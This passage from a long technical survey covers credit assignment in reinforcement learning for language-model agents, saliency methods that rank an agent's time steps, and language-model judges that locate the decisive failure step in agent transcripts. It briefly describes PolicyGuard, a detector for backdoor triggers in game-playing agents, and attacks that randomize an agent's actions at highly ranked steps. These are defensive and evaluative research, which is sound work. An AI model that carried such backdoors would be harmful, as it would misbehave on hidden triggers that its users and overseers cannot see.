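
The edits in runs 1 to 3 have an average return of 0.67. The faulty edit's return is 0.67 below that average, and adding its run's advantage of −0.50 gives −1.17. The edit in run 4 gets no step advantage because no other run shares the state in which it was made. GiGPO therefore correctly assigns more blame to the diagnosis in run 4 than to the edit that followed.

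In run 3, however, it gives −1.00 to a correct diagnosis, because it scores the diagnosis by a return that a later mistake ruined. Training can still work, because the correct diagnosis averages +0.33 across runs 1 to 3 while the wrong one gets −1.00, which moves the policy in the right direction. GRPO also moves the policy in the right direction (+0.17 and −0.50), even though it does not distinguish between steps.

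The two standard tests for these methods are ALFWorld, a set of household tasks in a text world with up to 50 steps per run, and WebShop, where the agent must find and buy a product that matches a description. With a seven-billion-parameter model, GiGPO had a 90.8% success rate on ALFWorld, compared with 77.6% for GRPO.

### Asking the agent to look back

*Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) combines both ideas in a method called HCAPO. The method adds the successful final state to the model's prompt and computes the probability the model now assigns to each action it took. The model only scores existing text, so this step takes about 8% of the training time. HCAPO divides each score by the run's average score, limits the result to a fixed range and multiplies it by the discounted return. It then adds a normalized version of this product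 to the GRPO advantage, but ignores negative hindsight signals in successful runs.

HCAPO reached 91.4% on ALFWorld and 73.8% on WebShop with the seven-billion-parameter model, about one point above GiGPO on each. An optional step that spreads credit over neighbouring steps raised the ALFWorld figure to 96.9%. On WebShop, the agent's runs averaged about 5.8 steps, compared with 7.8 under GRPO.

Dividing by the run's average departs from the original theory, which compares an action's hindsight probability with its probability beforehand. Take a run with one routine step, which has a probability of 0.99 with or without knowledge of the outcome, and one important choice, whose probability rises from 0.30 to 0.60 when the outcome is known. The ratios of hindsight probability to prior probability are 1 and 2. Dividing the hindsight scores by their average of 0.795 instead gives 1.25 and 0.75,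 so the routine step gets more credit than the important choice. A failed run also has a return of zero, so its hindsight values are zero at every step. Tan and colleagues warn that small models may give imprecise credit, and that a prompt containing the outcome differs from anything the agent normally sees.

In *Self-Credit* (Yin, Yin and colleagues, 2026), the agent identifies its own important steps. When its context fills up, it writes a summary that cites the earlier turns with the most useful evidence. Training gives extra credit to turns cited in successful runs, unless failed runs also cited a matching turn. If only failed runs cite a turn, and they do so repeatedly, it receives a larger penalty. On BrowseComp-Plus, where agents answer difficult questions by searching a fixed collection of documents, the method beat the strongest alternative by 8.5 points with an eight-billion-parameter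 model, or about seven of the 83 test questions. Comparing runs makes the agent's judgment of its own steps more reliable, but the method assumes that each turn contributes independently to the outcome, which is not true when a search helps only in combination with another.

### Correcting unreliable comparisons

*AdaStep* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives a real example of the error in run 3. In two WebShop runs, the agent chose the correct flavour of a meat snack from the same product page. It completed the purchase in 8 steps in one run, but looked through more pages in the other and took 23. Because discounting reduces the value of a later success, GiGPO gave the same correct click +3.33 in the 8-step run and −1.51 in the 23-step run.

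AdaStep reduces the weight of the step advantage at states where luck after the action explains most of the variation in returns. The ideal weight is

w = variance of the action values / total variance of the returns.

For the coding agent's diagnosis, the variance of the action values is 0.6 × 0.30² + 0.4 × 0.45² = 0.135. The total variance of a pass/fail result with a 60% success rate is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. The weight is therefore 0.135 / 0.24 ≈ 0.56, so even at this decisive choice, nearly half of the variation comes from what happens afterwards.

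With this weighting, the correct click gets +1.07 in the short run and +0.35 in the long one. In another example, the agent has to cool a pot but washes it instead, and later succeeds anyway. GiGPO gives the washing step +4.13, and AdaStep gives it +0.86. AdaStep's credit is still positive because it keeps the overall advantage of the successful run.

AdaStep raised the success rate from GiGPO's 92.7% to 97.7% on ALFWorld, and from 77.6% to 82.4% on WebShop. Its formula needs at least two different actions at a state and at least two returns for each action. At states without these, AdaStep uses GiGPO's full step advantage. When Wang and colleagues dropped the step advantage at those states, success on ALFWorld fell to 92.2%, no better than GiGPO, so the gain also depends on states where the formula can't be used.

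They also compared the credits with advantages estimated from separate samples, using 3,666 groups of matching WebShop states. AdaStep had the smallest error. This comparison is better evidence about the credits than a success rate, although the reference values also come from recorded runs.

Another weakness of matching states is that two runs can show the same screen after very different histories. Suppose an agent that has reproduced a bug tends to edit the open file, while one that has not tends to keep searching. Editing will then look better than searching, partly because the agents that edit have already reproduced the bug. *Contextual Credit Policy Optimization* (Han, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) therefore gives more weight to runs with similar histories. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, replacing these weights with equal ones lowered success by 3.7 points on ALFWorld and 2.6 on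 WebShop. The method also credits a step for the rise in estimated value over the next two steps. Han and colleagues acknowledge that this rewards being closer to the end of a successful run, which may encourage efficiency but does not identify what caused the success.

### What better training results prove

Training averages over a very large number of steps, so a credit signal can speed up learning by making the average less noisy, even if it does little to identify which steps mattered. Harutyunyan and colleagues prove, for example, that their credit based on returns equals the return minus a baseline of (π/h) × return, and that subtracting this baseline leaves the average policy update unchanged. The baseline removes much of the noise because it rises and falls with the return.

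*Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) offers a test of whether a useful signal also identifies important decisions. Its method, GACA, takes a weighted average of the whole run's advantage and GiGPO's step advantage. The weights depend on c, the per-token improbability of the agent's response divided by the average for the run. The step advantage gets a weight of 0.5 + 0.25c, capped at 1, and the run's advantage gets the rest. A response of average improbability (c = 1) therefore has a step weight of 0.75, and one that is twice as improbable (c = 2) has a step weight of 1.

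With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, GACA reached 96.9% success on ALFWorld. The best fixed mixture reached 93.1%, and shuffling the scores among the steps of each run reduced success to 88.5%. So it seemed to matter for training which steps received which weights. But each figure averages three evaluations of one selected checkpoint, so it does not measure how much results vary between training runs.

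The paper then examined 64 states, two from one run for each of 32 tasks. When the agent responded repeatedly from the same state, it chose different actions more often at the higher-scoring state of each pair (18% of the time compared with 10%), so the score does track the agent's indecision. To test whether the choice mattered, the researchers restored each state and let the agent continue after different actions. If the score marked consequential decisions, expected returns should have varied more between actions at the higher-scoring states. The estimated variation was lower there (0.17 compared with 0.25), with a 95% interval for the difference of −0.36 to 0.20. The test gives no clear evidence that the score marks consequential decisions, but it was too weak to rule this out because the agent chose the same action every time at 47 of the 64 states.

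The score may still help training for another reason. According to the paper's analysis, the best mixture of the two advantages depends on their errors, and the step comparison may be more reliable where responses are improbable. But the score could be badly misleading as an explanation of failures. An agent that confidently blames the wrong function would get a low score at the mistake that made it fail, while an unusually worded but harmless message would get a high score.

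The success rates are also difficult to compare across papers. All the figures below are for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and each paper's result is shown with the GRPO and GiGPO results it uses for comparison.

| Method | ALFWorld | GiGPO | GRPO | WebShop | GiGPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HCAPO | 91.4% | 90.8% | 77.6% | 73.8% | 72.8% | 66.1% |
| GACA | 98.2% | 90.8% or 95.6% | 77.6% | 83.6% | 75.2% or 77.8% | 66.1% |
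| AdaStep | 97.7% | 92.7% | 80.5% | 82.4% | 77.6% | 66.1% |

GACA beats GiGPO on ALFWorld by 7.4 points using the original GiGPO result, and by 2.6 points using a later result from an updated framework. The WebShop results also come from runs with different step limits, some 15 and some 30. Differences of a few points may therefore reflect the set-up as much as how a method assigns credit.

*From Reasoning to Agentic* proposes that credit claims state what kind of evidence supports them. The strongest kind comes from restoring a state and trying different actions. Recorded runs can also support a causal claim, but only if no unrecorded factor influences both the action and the outcome, and the agent sometimes takes each action. The survey treats ratios of policy probabilities, such as HCAPO's, as proxies until someone checks them against such evidence.

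More recorded runs may not help to credit a step. Suppose a hidden condition always determines which of two actions the agent takes, and every run succeeds. The first action might have worked in every run while the second would have failed in half of them, or the reverse might be true. The records would be identical in both cases because they never show both actions under the same condition.

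## Which time steps do saliency methods pick out in reinforcement learning agents?

While credit assignment methods help to train an agent, saliency methods help people understand it after training. The name comes from computer vision, where a saliency map is a heat map of the pixels in an image that most affected a network's output. For an agent that plays a video game, such a map shows which parts of the screen influenced its current action. Saliency over time instead ranks the steps of a run by how much they mattered to the final reward. In the tennis game Pong, a pixel map might highlight the ball, while a ranking over time might highlight the moments just before the ball reaches the agent's paddle.

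Researchers have paid far more attention to pixels than to time steps. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) reviews more than 250 papers, selected up to 2024. Of these, 32 use saliency maps to explain single actions. Only 13 explain a sequence of steps, and four of those pick out the most important elements of the sequence.

### Scoring states by the spread of action values

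In 2018, Dan Amir and Ofra Amir introduced HIGHLIGHTS, which summarizes an agent's behaviour by showing people short clips around its most important states. It scores a state by the difference between its best and worst action values:

I(s) = maxₐ Q(s, a) − minₐ Q(s, a).

The score is close to zero if all actions lead to about the same result. *Criticality and Safety Margins for Reinforcement Learning* (Grushin, Woods and colleagues, 2024) lists several similar scores, such as the best action value minus the average one, or the difference in probability between the agent's most and least probable actions.

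The spread depends on the situation, not on what the agent did in it. At the diagnosis in the earlier coding example, the spread is 0.90 − 0.15 = 0.75 in every run, even for an agent that always gets the diagnosis right and so has no value drop there. A high score therefore means the choice could have mattered, even if the agent was never likely to get it wrong.

The spread also depends on only two actions. Grushin and colleagues compare two situations with 21 possible actions each. In the first, the agent's choice earns 100 and the other 20 actions earn −100. In the second, the rewards are evenly spaced from −100 to 100, and the agent again chooses the best action.

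| Measure | One good action | Evenly spaced rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Best minus worst | 200 | 200 |
| Expected loss from one random action | 190 | 100 |
| Variance of the rewards | 1,814 | 3,667 |

A slip does nearly twice as much harm in the first situation, but the spread is the same in both, and the variance ranks them in the wrong order. In practice, the action values are also the agent's own estimates, and Grushin and colleagues point out that the action an agent considers worst may not be bad.

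### Predicting the return with EDGE

*EDGE* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2021) proposes a method that needs only recorded states, actions and final rewards, not access to the agent's networks. Like RUDDER, the method learns to predict the return, but it takes the importance of each step from the predictor's weights.

A recurrent network first reads the game and produces a vector for each step. A small second network turns the last of these into a vector that summarizes the whole game. A Gaussian process then assigns a number fₜ to each step. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions in which similar inputs tend to have similar outputs. Here the similarity of two vectors x and x′ is

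k(x, x′) = exp(−½ (x − x′)ᵀ Θ (x − x′)),

where Θ is a learned matrix. The similarity is 1 for identical vectors and approaches 0 as they move apart. EDGE adds together two Gaussian processes, one that compares individual steps and one that compares whole games. The last part is a linear predictor,

return ≈ w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + w_T f_T,

and the weight wₜ gives the importance of step t. For games with only a few possible results, a classifier with the same linear form takes its place.

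These weights are the same for every game, so step 40 has the same importance whether the ball is near the paddle or far away. Guo and colleagues explain a particular game by adding the steps that correlate strongly with the generally important ones. They also describe a variant in which a small network computes separate weights for each game. Fixed weights make some sense for games that start from similar states and unfold in similar ways, but would make little sense for a coding agent, whose fortieth step could be almost any action.

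Because EDGE predicts the return from recorded runs, it can also highlight a local correlate or symptom of the outcome instead of its cause. In a lost game of Pong, it highlighted the last few steps, where the agent misses the ball. Guo and colleagues think the agent was out of position. If so, the mistake came earlier, when the agent moved to the wrong place or failed to move.

*PolicyGuard* (Guo and Huang, 2026) uses the model's Gaussian process for a different purpose: detecting backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make an agent misbehave. It ignores the importance weights and flags steps where the model's uncertainty is unusually high. Across seven games, its average AUROC was about 0.86, meaning that a triggered step scored higher than a normal one about 86% of the time. The score measures how unfamiliar a step is, not how much it contributed to the result.

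### Replacing the agent's actions with random ones

Other methods interfere with the agent and observe what happens. Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *StateMask*, trained a second network, called a mask, for each finished agent. At every step, the mask reads the state and outputs 0 or 1. If it outputs 0, the agent acts as usual. If it outputs 1, a random action replaces the agent's choice. The aim of training is to replace as many actions as possible while minimizing

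|η(masked agent) − η(original agent)|,

where η is the expected total reward. The importance of a state is the probability that the mask leaves the agent alone there.

In Pong, the mask learned to intervene while the ball was flying away from the agent. In the strategy game StarCraft II, it marked the opening moves as important and the final assault as unimportant. By then the opposing army was gone, and the agent's units would attack the remaining buildings without orders.

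Across ten games, the masked agent's reward differed from the original agent's by 5.2% on average, and by 15.0% in the worst case, the card game DouDizhu. These figures are hard to interpret without knowing how many actions the mask replaced, because a mask that replaced none would leave the reward unchanged. The training objective can include a bonus for replacing actions, but Cheng and colleagues set its weight to zero in five of the ten games.

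The paper acknowledges another drawback of matching only the total reward. If random actions would gain five points in one state and lose five in another, the mask can randomize the actions in both and leave the total unchanged, so both states look unimportant. Backup opportunities cause a similar problem. Suppose an agent has two chances to score and needs only one. Acting randomly at either chance alone doesn't change the result, but acting randomly at both loses the game. The mask has to keep the agent's own action at one of them, but the objective doesn't determine which.

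*RICE* (Cheng, Wu and colleagues, 2024) simplified the training by assuming that in every state, a random action is on average no better than the agent's own. The masked agent then cannot beat the original, so the absolute value is unnecessary, and the mask maximizes the game's reward plus a small bonus for each intervention. This reduced training time by 16.8% on average and gave explanations of similar fidelity. However, the assumption rules out states where the agent's own action is on average worse than a random one, which someone looking for the agent's mistakes would especially want to find.

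StateMask and RICE learn one mask for all states. Grushin and colleagues measure a single moment directly. They define the criticality of step t as

c(t, n) = expected return if the agent acts normally − expected return if it acts randomly for n steps from t.

The result is in the game's own units, such as points lost. To estimate it, they restored the game at step t and ran at least ten continuations with random actions, adding more until the estimate was precise enough. They tested two agents on Pong and two on Beamrider, a shooting game, with n ranging from 1 to 32. Collecting the data took about a week on one machine.

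That is too slow for live monitoring, so they used the measurements to calibrate a score that is faster to compute, the spread of the agent's action values or log probabilities. They then used this score to calculate a safety margin, the number of random actions the agent can take before its expected loss exceeds a chosen limit, with about 95% confidence. In Beamrider, the score just before the agent's death was among the top 5% of all scores in 47% of games for one agent and 22% for the other, compared with about 5% expected if the score were unrelated to danger.

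The measured criticality would have been low at many of those deaths, because when the agent's own action destroys it, a random action is hardly worse and may be better. In a failed run, criticality can therefore highlight the steps where the agent's skill was keeping it alive and miss the mistake that killed it. Grushin and colleagues recognize this problem and suggest looking for a definition that avoids it. The score that takes less compute remained useful because an agent can estimate that its choice matters a great deal and still choose wrongly.

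### How researchers tested fidelity

An explanation is faithful if the steps it highlights are the ones that affected the result. Guo and colleagues devised a test of this for EDGE, and the StateMask and RICE experiments used versions of it. The test takes the highest-ranked steps of a recorded game and finds the longest unbroken stretch among them. It replays the recorded actions up to that stretch, substitutes random actions until the end of the stretch, and then lets the agent finish the game. In the form used for StateMask, where higher is better, the score is

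log(change in reward / largest possible change) − log(length of the stretch / length of the game).

In a 200-step game, a 40-step stretch where random actions always reverse the result scores log(1/0.2) ≈ 1.6. A single step where random actions change the reward by only 3% of the maximum scores log(0.03/0.005) ≈ 1.8. The test favors a large effect per step, so a single step that rarely matters can score higher than a stretch that always decides the game. It also uses the absolute change in reward, so a step where random actions turn a loss into a win counts the same as one where they turn a win into a loss.

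EDGE scored best in its own paper, on Pong and two games with simulated humanoid robots. In You-Shall-Not-Pass, a runner has to get past a blocker, and in Kick-And-Defend, a kicker faces a goalkeeper. StateMask later beat EDGE and the other methods tested on all ten games in its paper. But StateMask had an advantage because it is trained to find states where random actions leave the reward unchanged, and the test measures how much random actions change the reward. A high score confirms that the training worked, but it is not independent evidence that the highlighted steps explain the result.

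Cheng and colleagues also used the rankings to attack agents by replacing their actions with random ones at the 10% of steps ranked most important. The table shows the change in win rate, in percentage points.

| Game | EDGE | Value-max | LazyMDP | StateMask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | −63.0 | −0.4 | −36.2 | −84.9 |
| You-Shall-Not-Pass | −2.6 | −14.8 | −28.9 | −35.9 |
| Connect 4 | −33.3 | −26.3 | −22.6 | −35.4 |
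| DouDizhu | −0.3 | −18.6 | −25.2 | −29.9 |
| StarCraft II | −70.0 | −77.3 | −72.0 | −83.0 |

Attacking the steps StateMask picked did the most damage in every game, although its lead in Connect 4 and StarCraft II is small compared with the variation between repeated experiments. When the attack covered 30% of the steps in StarCraft II, the win rate fell by 97 points with all four methods, so the choice of steps no longer mattered.

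The comparison does not include the HIGHLIGHTS score. Cheng and colleagues cite HIGHLIGHTS as a source for value-max, but their version ranks states by V(s), which can be high even if every action in the state works equally well. LazyMDP, which subtracts the average action value from the best one, is the closest to HIGHLIGHTS. The table also lacks a column for randomly chosen steps, which would show how much of the damage comes from the rankings and how much comes from taking random actions at any 10% of steps.

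The RICE experiments do include a random baseline, though for retraining. The researchers continued training agents from a mix of normal starting points and states the mask had marked as critical, with an extra reward for exploring. In a driving simulator, this raised the average reward from 10.3 to 17.0, compared with 11.7 when they chose the states at random. In a network defence task, the reward rose from −23.6 to −20.0 with states from the mask and fell to −25.9 with random states. On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, the two ways of choosing states gave nearly the same result (3,664 and 3,649).

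In some tasks, the mask was therefore good at finding states worth practising. But Cheng and colleagues note that the agent may already act optimally in a critical state, so a critical state isn't necessarily one where the agent made an error.

Attempts to repair agents directly had smaller effects. Guo and colleagues replayed lost games with random actions at the steps EDGE highlighted, stored any actions that led to a win, and had the agent reuse them in matching states. Win rates rose by 1.2 to 2.9 percentage points. When Cheng and colleagues tried this procedure on the two humanoid games, using EDGE's steps gave no improvement, and using other methods' steps added at most 0.75 points.

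### When random actions take the agent somewhere new

Replaying a game with random actions during one stretch tests experimentally whether the result depended on the agent not acting randomly then. A substantial change in reward shows that it did, but doesn't show that a different sensible action would have changed the result. The runner in You-Shall-Not-Pass controls 17 continuous values at every step, and a few random settings in a row may be enough to knock it off balance. Nearly any moment when the robot is on its feet could then seem important.

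After the random actions, the agent has to continue from a state it may never have encountered in training. In Pong, Grushin and colleagues found that one agent sometimes lost a point during the random actions and another after they ended. In some cases, it was more likely to lose that second point after 16 random actions than after 32. Part of the measured loss therefore came from the agent's inability to recover, and a more robust agent might have lost only one point from the same position.

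Grushin and colleagues decided against defining criticality in terms of an optimal player. Such a definition would be independent of the agent's weaknesses, but they considered it impractical because finding an optimal player can be intractable. They also criticized earlier tests for examining only the steps that a method ranks highly. These tests can detect steps wrongly ranked as critical, but not critical steps that the method missed.

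The problem would be worse for a language-model agent because its actions are free text. A random string of words would make almost any step fail, so nearly every step would look critical.

### Testing saliency claims by changing the game

Pixel saliency maps have a similar weakness. Many methods blur or mask part of the screen and measure how the agent's output changes, but the game could never produce the altered image. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) reviewed 11 papers that used such maps and found 46 claims about what agents were doing. All 46 relied on reading bright areas of the map as a sign of the agent's focus, and 40 also explained what the agent had learned. Only three of the 46 came with further experimental evidence.

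Atrey and colleagues then tested three claims of this kind. They used Toybox, a set of rebuilt Atari games in which researchers can edit the underlying state, such as an enemy's position, and have the game redraw the screen. If a map reflects a concept the agent has learned, its bright areas should follow the matching feature of the game when that feature moves.

In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to destroy a wall of bricks, and skilled agents often open a tunnel through the wall and send the ball behind it. The saliency map was bright around the tunnel, which suggested that the agent had learned to aim at tunnels. To test this claim, the researchers moved the bricks sideways, and in a further test moved the ball and paddle as well. The brightness should have followed the tunnel if the claim were correct, but it faded when the bricks moved left and grew when they moved right,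 so its strength depended on the tunnel's position.

The other two claims concerned Amidar, a maze game similar to Pac-Man. The displayed score was often as bright on the saliency map as the player's own character, suggesting that the agent used it as a guide. The researchers froze the score, made it count down, reset it repeatedly or replaced it with random numbers. These changes reduced the agent's reward by different amounts, usually because it died early, so its play did depend on the score. But the brightness of the score hardly changed, so the map gave almost no indication of how the score affected play. The correlations between the change in reward and the change in brightness ranged from 0.04 to 0.27, and only one was statistically significant.

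Enemies also seemed brighter in the saliency maps when they were close to the player, which suggested that the agent had learned to watch for nearby threats. Over 1,000 recorded frames, one of the five enemies tended to be brighter when closer (a correlation of −0.28 between distance and brightness), but another showed a weaker tendency in the opposite direction (0.12). When Atrey and colleagues moved the enemies, all five correlations were between −0.07 and 0.04, and none was significant. They concluded that saliency maps are useful for finding hypotheses about an agent but cannot confirm them.

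Guo and colleagues tested one of their claims about time steps on a runner in You-Shall-Not-Pass that kept losing to an opponent who deliberately fell to the ground. In a lost game, their method, EDGE, gave the most weight to the steps where the opponent fell, which suggested that the sight of this was distracting the runner. When they hid the opponent from the runner at those steps, its win rate rose by 35 percentage points. Hiding the opponent at steps chosen by other methods raised it by 9 to 25 points. The experiment supports the idea that the runner was reacting to what it saw, and it is stronger evidence than the highlighted steps alone.

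## Can a language model find the decisive step by reading the transcript?

Replacing a language-model agent's actions with random text reveals little, but another language model, called a judge, can read the transcript of a failed run and try to identify the decisive step. The judge doesn't need access to the agent's networks or a new run of the agent. Researchers usually measure its success by step accuracy, the share of runs in which it names exactly the step that human annotators labelled.

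### The Who&When benchmark

Many of the published results use Who&When, the collection of 184 failed runs from Zhang and colleagues. The tasks are questions from GAIA and AssistantBench, two benchmarks that require agents to search for information and combine what they find. In 126 of the runs, an algorithm called CaptainAgent assembled a new team of agents for each question. These algorithm-generated runs have at most 10 steps. The other 58 runs come from Magentic-One, a hand-crafted system in which an orchestrator directs agents that browse the web, read files and write code. These runs have 5 to 130 steps.

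Three experts divided the runs among themselves. For each run they recorded the agent at fault, the decisive step and a reason, and they marked between 15% and 30% of their answers as uncertain. They discussed the uncertain cases until everyone agreed, then checked one another's work. This took about 84 hours, or 27 minutes per run. When several agents had made mistakes, the experts had to decide which mistake was serious enough to have caused the failure. They worked from the logs and sometimes visited the websites an agent had used, but they did not rerun the agents, so the labels are expert judgements.

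Zhang and colleagues tested three ways of presenting a run to a judge:

- **All at once:** the judge reads the whole log and names an agent and a step.
- **Step by step:** the judge reads the log one step at a time and stops at the first step it considers a mistake.
- **Binary search:** the judge decides which half of the log contains the mistake, then repeats this with the chosen half until one step remains.

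The table shows the step accuracy of GPT-4o, with and without the correct answer to the agents' question in the prompt.

| Protocol | Algorithm-generated, with answer | Algorithm-generated, without | Hand-crafted, with answer | Hand-crafted, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All at once | 12.5% | 13.5% | 5.3% | 3.5% |
| Step by step | 25.5% | 15.3% | 7.0% | 8.8% |
| Binary search | 24.0% | 16.6% | 6.9% | 6.9% |
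| Random guess | 19.1% | 19.1% | 4.2% | 4.2% |

On the hand-crafted runs, the best result is about five correct answers and the worst is two, so the ranking of the protocols is uncertain. All three were better at naming the agent than at finding the step. Reading the whole log at once gave the highest agent accuracy, 51% to 55%, but was usually the worst at finding the exact step. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the judge needs the whole log to compare the agents but has trouble locating a detail in a long text.

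Counting near misses as correct makes the results look better. On the hand-crafted runs, the all-at-once judge came within five steps of the label 43% of the time. But a window of five steps on either side covers 11 steps, a third of a 33-step run, so many of these hits could be luck. On runs of more than 90 steps, exact accuracy fell almost to zero with every protocol.

Combining two protocols helped somewhat. The judge first read the whole log to choose an agent, then went through only that agent's steps. This raised step accuracy on the hand-crafted runs to 12.3%, but used almost nine times as many tokens as a single reading. A judge that is often wrong about individual runs can still be useful in aggregate. With each protocol, the judge and the experts blamed the same agent most often across the hand-crafted runs.

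### How much better are newer models?

In *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) prompted several newer models on part of Who&When.

| Judge | Algorithm-generated: agent | Algorithm-generated: step | Hand-crafted: agent | Hand-crafted: step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61.9% | 50.8% | 57.1% | 25.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 65.1% | 52.4% | 67.9% | 35.7% |
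| Claude Sonnet 5 | 57.1% | 42.9% | 67.9% | 28.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 61.9% | 46.0% | 78.6% | 39.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.7% | 50.8% | 82.1% | 35.7% |

These step accuracies are far above GPT-4o's, especially on the long runs. The percentages are all multiples of 1/63 or 1/28, which suggests test sets of 63 and 28 runs. If so, the best of these judges found the decisive step in only four more hand-crafted runs than the worst.

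*CatchBench* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests ways of detecting agent failures before, during and after a run, and one of its tasks is finding the decisive step. For this task, it ran a larger comparison of eleven judges on all 126 algorithm-generated runs, leaving out the hand-crafted ones. Each judge read the whole log at once, with every step cut to 1,500 characters. Step accuracy ranged from 12.7% for Nova Micro, a small Amazon model, to 45.2% for GPT-5.5. In separate tests of later models, Claude Opus 5 scored between 45.2% and 47.6%, and GPT-6 Astra between 45.2% and 50.0%.

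Zhao and colleagues measured random guessing at 11.9%, well below the original study's 19.1%. The runs average 8.7 steps, so choosing a step uniformly at random should be right about 12% of the time. Against the 11.9% baseline, GPT-4o's all-at-once results on these runs were roughly at chance, not below it. A rule that ranks steps by position alone scored 15.9%, better than two of the eleven judges.

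The judges are more useful for narrowing the search. GPT-6 Astra placed the labelled step among its top three in 76% to 79% of runs. A statistical ranker that uses execution features and no language model did so in 61%, although its top-ranked step was correct only 21% of the time.

Small differences between strong judges mean little on this benchmark. GPT-5.5's accuracy of 45.2% has a 95% interval of 36.5% to 54.0%. When Zhao and colleagues ran Claude Opus 5 twice through the same service, its accuracy was identical, but it named a different step in 9 of the 126 trajectories. Zhang and colleagues had found that GPT-4o did better when it judged step by step, but this advantage largely disappeared in Zhao and colleagues' tests. Reading the whole transcript at once was best or tied for best with seven of the ten judges they tested on all three protocols.

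### Showing the judge what each agent saw

Models may answer wrongly partly because the log leaves out necessary information. Who&When records what each agent wrote, but not the full prompt and context it received. If an agent doesn't use a fact, the reader can't always tell whether it overlooked the fact or never saw it. Chen and colleagues estimate that developers could not reliably attribute at least 21% of the Who&When failures from these logs.

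The TraceElephant benchmark contains 220 failed runs from CaptainAgent, Magentic-One and SWE-agent, a coding agent. It records the input as well as the output of every model call, along with the tool logs and the system's configuration and design. Each run also comes with an environment for rerunning the system. The main judge is an agent that searches these records for the information it needs.

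This judge's step accuracy was 30% with the complete record. Removing the inputs lowered it to 19%, and also removing the configuration and design information lowered it to 17%. Chen and colleagues describe the difference between 17% and 30% as a 76% improvement, which is a relative figure. The judge's prompt in these experiments included the correct answer or test result. When they removed that answer or result but kept the rest of the record, accuracy was 26%.

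Letting the judge rerun the system from its candidate steps raised accuracy from 30.3% to 33.3%, or about six more correct answers across 220 runs. The gain may be small partly because the method makes limited use of the environment, mostly replaying single steps to check its candidates.

For Magentic-One, the judge found 52% of the decisive steps in the last third of a run but only 8% of those in the first third. Chen and colleagues suggest that an early planning error may not become visible until later work fails, whereas late failures often leave direct evidence such as conflicting information. A judge that mostly finds late errors would help least with early ones, which are the hardest to debug.

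These accuracies are not directly comparable with those on Who&When, because TraceElephant labels the step at which failure became inevitable. The labels are also uncertain. Before discussion, the annotators' agreement on the step had a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.64, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

### Checking the run against explicit rules

A judge can also miss an error because finding it requires a tedious comparison. Suppose a shopping assistant retrieves a product list and tells the customer that 11 T-shirt options are available. To check this, the judge has to count the available options in the tool's output. *AGENTRX* (Barke, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) automates such checks and passes the results to the judge.

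The AgentRx system uses a language model to write constraints from the tool descriptions, any policy the agent must follow, and the run so far. Each constraint has a condition for when it applies and a statement that must then be true. In the T-shirt example, the constraint applies when the assistant reports a count and requires that count to match the tool's output. Code checks constraints of this kind, and a language model checks those that need interpretation. The judge then reads the transcript with a list of violations and the evidence for each, but it may dismiss a violation as irrelevant.

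The AgentRx benchmark has 170 failed runs, each labelled with the first failure the agent did not recover from. The table shows how much more accurate GPT-5 was as the judge with the violations than without them.

| Runs | Number | Judge alone | Judge with violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retail customer service | 39 | 29.9% | 42.7% |
| Cloud incident response | 42 | 80.2% | 81.7% |
| Magentic-One | 44 | 32.6% | 34.1% |
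| Mixed runs from earlier benchmarks | 45 | 51.9% | 61.5% |

The gains equal about five runs in customer service, four in the mixed set and less than one in each of the others. Accuracy on the cloud incidents was high from the start, probably because half of those runs have three steps or fewer. Retail agents follow a written policy, which gives the system more rules to check, while the Magentic-One runs have none.

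Barke and colleagues report that AgentRx improves on earlier work by 75% on average, but their baseline is an adapted version of the Who&When method. On the retail runs, this baseline scored 18.8% and AgentRx scored 24 points higher. GPT-5 scored 29.9% when given the AgentRx prompt without the constraint violations, so only about half of the improvement on those runs came from the constraints.

Violations can also lead the judge to pick a symptom instead of the decisive mistake. In one Magentic-One run, the orchestrator planned its next steps as if it had downloaded a PDF, when it had not. The checks correctly flagged a content-policy block at step 51, and the judge chose that step, but the decisive mistake had come earlier.

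### Tracing an error back to its source

*FALAT* tries to avoid blaming symptoms by working out which steps depend on which. It first uses the task, the agents' roles, the available tools and the wrong final answer to predict how a competent run would go. It ignores the intermediate steps at this stage because reasoning that follows from an early mistake can still be consistent. It then compares summaries of the actual run with this prediction and collects suspicious steps.

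Next, it classifies how each suspicious step relates to the earlier ones. A later step may build on an earlier one, repeat it, correct it, introduce a new error, or be unrelated to it. The method also looks for dead ends, which are steps whose results no later step uses. In the five-step coding run, the edit to the helper function builds on the wrong diagnosis, so the method attributes the failure to the diagnosis. If the agent had later discovered and reversed the edit, the method would have dropped the diagnosis as a candidate. Finally, it keeps up to three candidates and assesses whether correcting each one would have produced the right answer.

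FALAT's best step accuracy on Who&When is 46.0% for the algorithm-generated runs and 29.1% for the hand-crafted ones. An earlier specialized method, CHIEF, scored 37.3% and 17.0% with the same underlying models. Dependency tracing therefore seems to help a given model, particularly on long runs. But in CatchBench, GPT-5.5 scored about as well on the algorithm-generated runs with a single prompt, so a stronger judge may make some of this structure unnecessary.

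Another approach is to train a model for attribution. *AgenTracer*, published in 2025, created training examples by planting errors in runs and testing counterfactual changes, then used reinforcement learning to train a small model to name both the agent and the step. Chen and colleagues cite it as a sign that small specialized models can outperform larger general ones. However, *FALAT* cites evidence that trained tracers generalize poorly to new settings.

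A researcher who plants an error knows exactly where it is, but planting it can leave a trace. Zhao and colleagues altered the recorded dependencies between steps in real coding runs, then found that a simple check for a pattern only their editing produced could identify the altered steps perfectly. They therefore did not count results on those runs as evidence of how well a method finds failures.

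### What a linear probe can recover

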